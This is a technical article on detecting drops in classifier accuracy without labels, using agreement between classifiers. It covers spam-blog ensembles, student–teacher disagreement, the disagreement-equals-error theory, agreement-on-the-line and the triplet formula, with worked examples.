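# Detecting changes in classifier accuracy over time without labels, from agreement between classifiers

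## The problem of watching accuracy without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "legitimate mail", or mammograms into "call back for tests" and "no sign of cancer". Its accuracy is the share of items it sorts correctly. Before release, developers measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of items that people have already labelled with their correct classes, called true labels. After release, the classifier works on new items that nobody has labelled, so its accuracy can fall for months before anyone notices.

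Agreement-based monitoring methods are designed to catch falls in accuracy. An operator runs several classifiers on the same stream of items, counts how often they give the same answer, and looks for changes in the counts from one day or month to the next. This requires no true labels, but what the operator can infer about accuracy from the counts depends on further assumptions. The methods differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

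### Why labels come late, cost too much or never come

Breast screening is an extreme case of delay. The UK screens women every three years, and a missed cancer may surface only between visits or at the next one. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on scans from 115,973 women and used 39 months of follow-up to determine who had cancer. When they later ran the system on live cases at 12 London sites, without letting it influence care, they could not wait that long, so after about two weeks they checked the recall rate, the share of women the system would call back. It was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, so the team moved the threshold to make the system recall fewer women.

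That was probably the right decision, but recall rate is a weak proxy for accuracy. The team had set the original threshold on scans from 2016. They later suspected newer scanning machines, changed habits among the human readers and a different mix of cases, but they could not distinguish between these causes using the recall rate alone.

Most delays are shorter but still long enough to matter. In fraud detection, labels typically take 30 to 180 days to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine clinical use for 18 to 24 months. True labels arrived within one to three days for transfers to intensive care, but took two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. Nobody altered the models during the study, but the sepsis model's AUROC fell from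 0.80 to 0.75 and an imaging model's fell from 0.86 to 0.79. AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive calls that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm based on true labels went off soon after the decline began when labels arrived immediately, and several steps late when they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period. The experiment also tested label-free monitors, which gave no reliable signal.

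In content moderation the larger obstacle is cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Such studies used to rely on human reviewers, which made them slow and expensive, so companies ran them infrequently. Violations are also rare, so a random sample contains few of them. For the rarest kinds, Meta publishes only an upper limit, because a precise figure would take a very large number of samples. Meta also concedes that its human labellers sometimes make mistakes. The trade publication PPC Land reports that expert reviewers need about two months of training to become fully competent, and that several thousand good labels take several months to collect.

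Pinterest now uses a large language model to label a daily sample, which is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. But the model is also a classifier and makes errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless items will produce about one false alarm for every violation it correctly flags. The labeller's accuracy can also drift, for instance when its maker updates the model, so Pinterest keeps checking it against human experts.

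These cases are typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists missing true labels and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers that practitioners report. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

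When labels are missing, the usual approach is to compare new inputs with old ones and raise an alarm if their distribution changes. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that the changes these tests find may not affect performance. *Label-Free Detection* describes deployed supply-chain models for which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Agreement between classifiers is at least a step closer to accuracy, because it depends on the classifiers' decisions.

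### What can change

Accuracy combines a classifier's performance on positive and negative items. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that it labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. In the London team's large retrospective test, Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 0.541, so it flagged about 54 of every 100 women with cancer, counting cancers found up to 39 months later. Its specificity was 0.943. Only 1.7% of the women had cancer, so its overall accuracy was about 0.94. A program that labeled every woman healthy would have had an accuracy of 0.98 without detecting any cancers.

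*Performance drift* is a change over time in a classifier's accuracy, measured against the true labels. For example, a spam filter's performance has drifted if it sorts 95 of 100 emails correctly in January and 88 of 100 in June. The other kinds of change happen in the world around the classifier, and may or may not cause performance drift.

*Input drift* is a change in the distribution of the items that the classifier receives. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ageing X-ray lamp, which changes the images even though the patients are the same. In the mammography study, the system recalled 10.9% of the women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer. Some inputs may also belong to none of the classes that the classifier knows. *Detection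 of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that separates cats from dogs, which must get every rabbit wrong.

*Concept change* is a change in which label is correct for a given item. Pinterest judges each item by the policy in effect at the time, so the same picture can go from acceptable to a violation when the policy is rewritten.

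*Class-mix change* is a change in the share of items that belong to each class, as when a pet-photo service receives more dogs than cats one year and more cats than dogs the next. It can change a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier handles each class exactly as before. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, accuracy is 0.80 when half of the items are positive and 0.74 when a fifth are. According to the 2021 paper on automatic drift detection, class-mix change would not normally affect accuracy. That is true of a classifier that does equally well on both classes, but not of many others.

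The meaning of "concept drift" varies between papers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses it for any change in the distribution of the data, and distinguishes "real drift", a change in the label that goes with a given input, from "virtual drift", a change in the inputs alone. Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and call a change in the inputs "covariate shift".

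### Counting agreement

To track changes over time, an operator first divides the stream into *segments*, such as a day, a month or 1,000 consecutive items, and computes the statistics for each segment. Often one past segment serves as a *reference period*, for which the operator has labels or at least trusts the classifiers' accuracy.

The *agreement rate* of two classifiers in a segment is the share of items to which both give the same label. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, used it to monitor filters for spam blogs, whose authors keep changing tactics to get past the filters. They called it mutual agreement. For classifiers i and j and a segment of n items x₁ to xₙ,

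MAᵢⱼ = (1/n) × Σₖ δ(fᵢ(xₖ) = fⱼ(xₖ)),

where fᵢ(xₖ) is the label that classifier i gives to item k, and δ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. Hospitals can apply the same idea to single cases. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a group of separately trained models performs the same task as a commercial detector of brain haemorrhage, and the level of agreement tells the radiologist how far to trust the detector on the scan at hand.

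*Vote-pattern counts* keep more detail. They record how often each combination of labels from all the classifiers occurs in a segment. Three binary classifiers, which choose between two labels, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Here is an invented segment of ten emails, with 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail:

| Email | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
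| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 001 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

Classifiers 1 and 2 give the same label to every email except numbers 5 and 8, so their agreement rate is 0.8. Classifier 3 has an agreement rate of 0.6 with each of the other two. The pattern 000 occurs three times, 111 and 110 twice each, 101, 011 and 001 once each, and 100 and 010 not at all. These pattern counts determine the agreement rates. For example, classifiers 1 and 2 agree in the patterns 111, 110, 000 and 001, which account for 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 of the ten emails. The agreement rates don't determine the pattern counts, because three rates are too few to fix eight counts.

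The tally did not require knowing which emails were spam. But the votes depend only on the items and the classifiers, so every count stays the same if the concept changes but the items do not.

### Three classifiers, two answers

Suppose that three binary classifiers have accuracies p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7, and that each is equally accurate on both classes, so its sensitivity and specificity equal its accuracy. Suppose also that their errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given an item's true label, an error by one classifier doesn't change the probability of an error by another.

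Two binary classifiers agree on an item in exactly two situations. Either both are right, or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong label for them to give. Under independence the probability that classifiers 1 and 2 are both right is p₁p₂, and the probability that both are wrong is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement rate is the sum:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For the three pairs this gives

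- classifiers 1 and 2: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- classifiers 1 and 3: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66
- classifiers 2 and 3: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The class mix does not affect these figures, because each classifier is equally accurate on both classes, but it does affect how often each vote pattern occurs. In a segment of 1,000 items, half of them positive, the expected counts are 255 each for 111 and 000, 115 each for 110 and 001, 75 each for 101 and 010, and 55 each for 011 and 100.

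An operator without labels has to infer the accuracies from the agreement rates, but different accuracies can produce the same rates. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first two agree at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and the other pairs agree at rates of 0.66 and 0.62. These are the same rates as before, because replacing every accuracy p by 1 − p only swaps the two terms of the sum. A longer segment does not distinguish this trio from the good one. The full pattern counts may not either, because if the share of positive items also flips, say from 30% to 70%, both trios produce the same eight expected counts. Statisticians say that the accuracies are not *identifiable*, meaning that the observable data do not determine them without an added assumption.

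The usual added assumption is that most of the classifiers beat random guessing. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies the idea to particle physics, requires more than half of them to have a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.5. This allows values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but rules out their mirror image, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The assumption seems mild for classifiers that passed a test before release, since a binary classifier with an accuracy of 0.1 would have to be very consistently wrong.

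Independence is a much stronger assumption. Three copies of one classifier agree on every item, however accurate they are, and Chinavle and colleagues conceded that two spam filters can agree and both be wrong.

Researchers have taken five views of what to do with the counts. The simplest is to raise an alarm when agreement falls below its level in the reference period, without calculating any classifier's accuracy. A second approach assumes that three classifiers make independent errors and solves their agreement equations for the accuracy of each. Where only two classifiers are available, a third approach uses differences between time segments in place of the missing classifier. Sceptics reply that disagreement can prove only that the classifiers cannot all be as accurate as their operator believes. Others hold that ordinary classifiers are too alike for their agreement to mean much, so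 developers must train models to disagree. Researchers disagree about whether classifiers make independent errors in practice, whether a change in agreement means lost accuracy or a changed population, and how much data a segment needs before its counts can support any conclusion.

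## The view that falling agreement is itself the alarm

To use falling agreement as an alarm, an operator records the agreement rate of each pair of classifiers in a reference period and picks a fraction, say 95%. When a pair's rate in a later segment falls below that fraction of its reference rate, the operator investigates or retrains.

This is better founded than it may look, because it does not need the classifiers to make independent errors. When two binary classifiers disagree on an item, exactly one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, D the share of items on which they disagree, and B the share that both get wrong. Then

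e₁ + e₂ = D + 2B

If D rises, the two classifiers are making more errors in total, unless B has fallen by at least half as much. B can fall that much, but a change that breaks one classifier or makes the items harder will often add to the shared errors too.

If the two classifiers' errors are independent and classifier 1 loses some accuracy, agreement falls by that loss times (2p₂ − 1), where p₂ is the accuracy of classifier 2. For example, if classifier 1's accuracy p₁ drops from 0.9 to 0.8 while p₂ stays at 0.8, agreement drops from 0.74 to 0.68. The signal is stronger when classifier 2 is more accurate and disappears when classifier 2 guesses at random.

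Some false alarms are also acceptable. Usually they only lead somebody to label a few hundred recent items or retrain a model, which tends to be less of a burden than months of unnoticed errors. Missed declines are the bigger worry, because if both classifiers start to make the same mistakes, B grows but D may not change.

### The spam-blog experiments

Chinavle and colleagues tried to keep shared mistakes rare by giving each classifier different features of a blog. One used the blog's words, and others used its HTML tags, its outgoing links, the text of those links or short runs of characters. They argued that a spammer is unlikely to change all of these at once. Spammers often paste in text from legitimate sites, for instance. This may fool the word-based classifier, but it doesn't change the tags, so the tag-based classifier keeps working and the two begin to disagree. Adding more classifiers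 makes it less likely that most of them fail together, provided they stay diverse. To keep them diverse, the team left out classifiers whose features were close to those of the word-based one.

The data were 1,400 hand-labelled blogs from 2005 and 1,500 from 2006, half of them spam in each year. The first experiment used two classifiers, one for words and one for tags. They agreed 76% of the time when trained and tested on separate portions of the 2005 blogs, and 69.5% of the time when trained on the 2005 blogs and tested on the 2006 blogs. By the identity above, their average error rate was at least half their disagreement rate, which gives a minimum of 12% for 2005 and about 15% for 2006.

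The team then used the alarm to trigger retraining. They checked agreement after every 100 blogs, and if it was below 72.2% (95% of 76%), they retrained both classifiers, using the ensemble's own predictions as labels. Across five runs, they retrained an average of 1.2 times per run, compared with 14 when they retrained after every check. Agreement was 79.5% with the alarm and 82.7% when they retrained every time.

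That experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. A second one, with five classifiers and therefore ten pairs, measured the accuracy of the whole ensemble:

| Policy | Classifiers retrained, average total | Accuracy, ensemble's own labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| Retrain the classifier in the most weak pairs | 6.8 | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Retrain every classifier in a weak pair | 17.6 | 95.0% | 95.9% |
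| Retrain all five at every check | 65 | 95.1% | 96.4% |

(A weak pair is one whose agreement has fallen below the threshold. The totals are for retraining on the ensemble's own labels; with true labels they were 7, 14.75 and 65.)

The policy that required the least work got most of the benefit of constant retraining for about a tenth of the work and with no new labels. But the team fed in the 2006 blogs in random order, so the stream changed only once, at the start. Most of the work in any schedule that retrains 14 times after one change will be wasted. A single retraining on a fixed date would have been a fairer comparison, but the team did not test it. A shuffled stream also can't show whether the alarm would follow a gradual decline. The two samples came from different places as well. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, and the 2006 blogs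 came from a server that receives notices of new posts. Finally, 100 blogs are few enough for chance alone to set off some alarms.

### A student in place of the second classifier

Many operators have only one classifier. *STUDD* (2021) describes a way to build a companion for it, which works as follows:

1. Train the main classifier, called the teacher, on a batch of labelled items.
2. Run the teacher on the same items and record its answers.
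3. Train a second model, the student, on those items, with the teacher's answers in place of the true labels.
4. Run both on the live stream. Record 1 when their labels differ and 0 when they match.
5. Pass these values to a change detector. The Page–Hinkley test, for example, keeps a running average, adds up the amounts by which new values exceed it, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.
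6. After an alarm, obtain labels for a batch of recent items and retrain both models.

The student imitates the teacher well on items like those in the training batch. If the stream moves to unfamiliar items, the student should imitate the teacher less well and disagree with it more often.

Cerqueira, Gomes and Bifet, in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection using a Student–Teacher Approach*, tested an earlier version on two data sets. One has 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, where the task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its recent average. The other has 581,012 records of forest cover. They trained both models on the first 60% of each stream. At a random later point, they simulated a change by shuffling the values of half the input variables among the items of one class. They repeated this 50 times and counted how many items passed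 before an alarm.

The table compares three monitors. The first two use ADWIN, a change detector that compares the older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. The third is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the teacher's recent outputs with its slightly older ones and needs neither a student nor labels.

| Data | What the monitor tracks | Average delay (items) | Changes missed | Average items between false alarms |
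|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Student–teacher disagreement | 2,786 | 12% | 11,439 |
| Electricity | Teacher's true errors | 986 | 0% | 18,372 |
| Electricity | Teacher's outputs alone | 574 | 4% | 2,071 |
| Forest cover | Student–teacher disagreement | 5,411 | 6% | 15,792 |
| Forest cover | Teacher's true errors | 3,070 | 0% | 5,806 |
| Forest cover | Teacher's outputs alone | 850 | 0% | 1,771 |

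At one record every half hour, a delay of 2,786 items is about 58 days. With true labels, the delay would have been about three weeks. With the Page–Hinkley test instead of ADWIN, the student method was slightly slower and missed 18% of the changes in the electricity data and 17% in the forest data. Cerqueira and colleagues call their method conservative, which seems right, because it raises far fewer false alarms than the test on the teacher's outputs but is much slower and misses more changes.

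They did not report how much accuracy the teacher lost after each artificial change. They showed that student–teacher disagreement responds to altered inputs, but an operator would still have to find out whether the alteration reduced the teacher's accuracy.

The finished student method later ran on 19 benchmark streams without artificial changes of this kind. A detector with access to every true label raised at least one alarm on 16 of them, and these alarms served as the reference. The student method missed the change on three of the 16 streams. It raised no false alarms, meaning alarms well before the reference.

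A stream of bicycle-rental records exposed a more basic weakness. Around the 5,000th item, the teacher's predictions were no better than chance, but the student predicted them perfectly, so disagreement was zero and the detector raised no alarm. The same would happen with a teacher that gives every item the same label, because the student could easily imitate it. The method works only if the teacher's decisions are complicated enough for the student to get them wrong when the inputs change.

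### Classifiers that keep learning

Mahdi, Pardede and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Reaction to Sudden Concept Drift in the Absence of Class Labels*, reported far shorter delays. Their detector uses a measure of diversity from research on ensembles. Two different classifiers, a decision tree and a perceptron (a simple linear classifier), label each item. The detector counts how often both say 1 (N₁₁), both say 0 (N₀₀), or they differ in one direction or the other (N₁₀ and N₀₁). The disagreement measure is

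D = (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / (N₁₁ + N₀₀ + N₁₀ + N₀₁),

which is 1 minus the agreement rate. A sharp change in D signals drift. Because the detector is meant for streams in which only some items have labels, it also includes a clustering step that groups similar items.

On three synthetic streams, each with four sudden changes, the detector found every change, with average delays of 36, 24 and 36 items. Mahdi and colleagues concluded that it reacts with less delay than existing detectors. This is true of most of the detectors they tested, but STEPD was faster on two of the three streams, with delays of 27, 33 and 29 items when paired with the same kind of decision tree. STEPD compares a classifier's recent errors with its earlier ones, so it needs true labels. Mahdi and colleagues include false alarms among their measures, but their results tables give no counts of them.

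A larger problem with treating these results as support for label-free monitoring is that the detector needed labels. After each change in the streams, every positive item became negative and vice versa, while the inputs kept the same distribution. Such a pure concept change does not alter the votes of fixed classifiers, so the detector can have succeeded only because its classifiers received labels from after the change and adapted at different speeds. Consistent with this, *Diversity Measure for Drift Detection in Data Streams* (Mahdi, Bevinakoppa and Singh, 2025) describes the original version of the method as one for fully supervised classification. An operator who receives no labels therefore cannot expect the same short delays, though they are encouraging for one who receives some labels promptly.

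### When disagreement equals error

None of these experiments links how much agreement falls to how much accuracy falls. Research on neural networks between 2020 and 2022 offered such a link.

In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of identical models on separate sets of data and noticed that the two disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this remains nearly true when both models see the same training data and differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, models trained on separate data had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the test images. For models that differed only in their starting weights, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%.

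This is surprising, because two classifiers with error rate ε can disagree on any share of items from 0 to 2ε. In the binary case, e₁ + e₂ = D + 2B, where D is the share of items they disagree on and B is the share both get wrong. If D = ε, then B = ε/2, so each network shares half of its errors with the other. Independent classifiers share far fewer. With error rates of 10%, they would disagree on 18% of items, while copies of the kind that Jiang and colleagues studied would disagree on about 10%. An operator who sees 18% disagreement would therefore infer an error rate of 10% if they assume the classifiers are independent, and 18% if they assume the classifiers behave like those copies.

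Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds, on average over pairs of copies, if the ensemble of all possible copies is *calibrated*, meaning that the share of copies voting for a class matches the share of items that belong to it. For example, among emails that 80% of the copies call spam, 80% must be spam.

The proof for two classes is short. Take all the items that a share q of the copies assign to class 0.

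- Draw two copies at random. They disagree if the first says 0 and the second says 1, or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of these items truly belongs to class 0. A random copy gets such an item wrong with probability 1 − q.
- The remaining share, 1 − q, belongs to class 1. A random copy gets one of these wrong with probability q.
- The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the expected disagreement.

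With q = 0.8, disagreement and error both equal 0.32. Since they are equal for every value of q, they are equal over the whole data set. Jiang and colleagues extended the result to more than two classes under a weaker condition, that calibration holds on average over the classes. They also showed that the gap between disagreement and error is never larger than a particular measure of calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the gap was between 0.012 and 0.033, and the calibration error was between 0.044 and 0.101.

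The theorem allows the test data to differ from the training data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. Monitoring relies on that condition. Suppose spammers change tactics, so that only half of the emails that 80% of the copies call spam are spam. The copies still disagree on 32% of these emails, because their votes have not changed, but their error rate is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

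In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) mainly objected that it is circular to assume calibration in order to estimate error from disagreement. They first gave a simpler proof, without an ensemble, that a calibrated model's expected disagreement equals its error. If a probabilistic model's answers are drawn at random according to its own probabilities, their expected disagreement is the error rate the model predicts for itself. A calibrated model predicts its own error correctly almost by definition. But checking that a model is still calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly.

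They also tested whether one could assume that calibration persists. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures of the same ten classes from another collection. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included items with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Two other image collections showed the same pattern. So the theorem's guarantee is weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an operator most needs it.

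Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels and, after reading a preprint of the criticism, added a caveat to their paper that unless one already knows that calibration holds, checking it takes labelled data and would "defeat the purpose" of the method. They maintained that calibration seems a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data. That defence does little for monitoring, which is meant to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data.

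The observed link between disagreement and error is more robust than the theorem. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as calibration got worse. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on general images, disagreement roughly equalled error in all but three of the twelve combinations of training and test styles. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. These results support using disagreement as an alarm more strongly than they support treating it as an exact error rate, because an alarm only requires disagreement and error to rise together.

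### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found another regularity that does not require calibration. Earlier researchers had measured the accuracy of many models on ordinary test data and on changed data, and plotted one against the other. For many kinds of change, the points fall close to a straight line. The fit is better after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which replaces each proportion with the corresponding point on a normal curve and so stretches the scale near 0 and 1.

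Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of neural networks in the same way. When the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on changed data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on ordinary data) + b

An operator can estimate a and b from the second line without labels for the changed data, then put a model's known accuracy into the first line to estimate its accuracy after the change. The team tried this on more than 20 benchmarks. Five of them show the range of results. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

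| Changed data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a new sample of similar photos | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

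For the satellite images, the agreement line has an intercept of −0.121. A network that was 60% accurate on ordinary data has a probit value of 0.253, so its predicted value on the changed data is 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or an accuracy of 54.8%. The true accuracy line, with an intercept of −0.163, gives 53.1%. This error of 1.7 percentage points is typical, since the estimates were off by 2 points or less on average where the lines held.

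The method did worse on the tissue slides and the wildlife cameras, though still better than the competing methods the team tried. For the tissue slides, the two slopes nearly match, but the points are so scattered that the lines mean little. The operator can spot this problem without labels, because when accuracies did not follow a line, agreement rates did not either. That is an advantage over the calibration theorem, whose condition nobody can check without labels. But the check relies on a pattern in past benchmarks. Baek and colleagues wrote that there is no prior reason to expect agreement and accuracy to be connected in this way, and a new kind of change could break the connection.

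The pattern also seems to hold only for neural networks. On the foggy photographs, the accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regressions lay on the same line as the networks' accuracies, but the agreement rates of these other models did not. An operator who used the agreement line to estimate their accuracy would get it wrong, even if the points fit the line well.

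Each of these benchmarks compares one ordinary data set with one changed data set. In a stream, every segment may have changed in its own way, so the operator would have to fit a new line for each one, using enough models of differing accuracy to determine the slope. Baek and colleagues used 50 models for one of their main benchmarks and at least 150 for each of the others, which is more than most operators would want to run. They also found that intermediate versions of a single network, saved during one training run, fall on the agreement line. An operator may therefore be able to use less computation by saving some of these versions before release and running them alongside the finished model.

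## Calculating each classifier's accuracy from three-way agreement

An agreement alarm can signal that a classifier has probably got worse, but not by how much. With three classifiers that make independent errors, the operator can calculate the accuracy of each one. Each of the three pairs has its own agreement rate, so there are as many measurements as unknown accuracies. The operator can repeat the calculation in every segment and needs no labels from a reference period.

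The problem first came up in medicine, where in 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate the error rates of clinicians who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Their procedure, expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess at the true labels and calculates how often each clinician departs from it. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the clinicians who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) reports that Dawid and Skene admitted they did not know how accurate the resulting estimates were.

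In 2014 two groups replaced the repeated guessing with equations. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell related the agreement rates of a group of classifiers to their error rates. Parisi, Strino, Nadler and Kluger used the covariances between classifiers' votes. If errors are independent, each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, and matrix algebra can recover those numbers. Bonald and Combes then reduced the calculation to a short formula for crowdsourcing platforms, which pay many people to label the same items. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the same formula to combine error-prone labelling rules and called it the triplet method.

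### The triplet formula

Suppose that each classifier is equally accurate on both classes and that errors are independent. The agreement rate of classifiers 1 and 2 is then a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), as before. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a product:

C₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1 = 4p₁p₂ − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

C₁₂ is 1 if the two classifiers always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. The factor 2p − 1, which Bonald and Combes call reliability, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random.

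The other two pairs give similar products. Multiplying the two that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third cancels everything except classifier 1's own factor:

C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = (2p₁ − 1)²

2p₁ − 1 = √(C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃)

Swapping the indices gives the accuracies of the other two classifiers.

Take the trio with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and suppose that classifier 1 falls to 0.7 while the others stay the same:

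| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Agreement of 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Agreement of 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C₁₂, C₁₃, C₂₃ | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.16, 0.24 |
| (2p₁ − 1)² | 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 | 0.24 × 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.16 |
| Estimated p₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Estimated p₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimated p₃ | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only classifiers 2 and 3 still agree with each other at the same rate, which already indicates that classifier 1 got worse. The formula also shows how much its accuracy fell. It would work even if all three classifiers got worse at once and no pair's agreement rate stayed the same.

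Two classifiers are not enough, because their single agreement rate determines only the product of their reliabilities. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 give C₁₂ = 0.48, but so do accuracies of 0.99 and about 0.745. An operator with two classifiers needs another equation from elsewhere, such as from other time segments. Adding a third classifier that guesses at random doesn't help, because its C with each of the others is zero. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three informative classifiers.

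They also require the reliabilities to add up to more than zero. The square root can be positive or negative, and this condition rules out the solution in which every reliability has the wrong sign. It still allows one classifier to be worse than chance. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for example, C₁₂ is 0.48, but C₁₃ and C₂₃ are −0.32 and −0.24. The two negative values show that classifier 3's reliability has the opposite sign from the other two.

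With more than three classifiers, each one belongs to several trios. Bonald and Combes estimate a classifier's accuracy using the pair of others whose C is furthest from zero, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies sampling errors. Fu and colleagues calculate the accuracy from every valid trio and take the mean or median.

### Why independent errors are not enough

The formula works only if each classifier is about as accurate on positive items as on negative ones. Conditional independence does not guarantee this, because it concerns errors within a class.

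Suppose that three classifiers each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, that their errors are independent within each class, and that half the items are positive. Their errors are still correlated across the whole stream, because an item that classifier 1 gets wrong is probably positive, and classifier 2 is more likely to get positives wrong. The two classifiers agree on 52% of positives and 82% of negatives, or 67% overall, which makes C equal to 0.34 for every pair. The triplet formula then gives an accuracy of (1 + √0.34) / 2 ≈ 0.79, when the true accuracy is 0.75.

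In general, if a share s of the items is positive,

C₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4s(1 − s) × (sensitivity₁ − specificity₁) × (sensitivity₂ − specificity₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are overall accuracies. The extra term disappears if either classifier in the pair does equally well on both classes, so the formula tolerates one lopsided classifier in a trio but not two. This matters in practice. Google's mammography system was far more accurate on healthy women than on women with cancer, and three systems of that kind would break the assumption badly. The error would be fairly small in breast screening, where few women have cancer and s(1 − s) is therefore small, but it would change whenever the class mix did.

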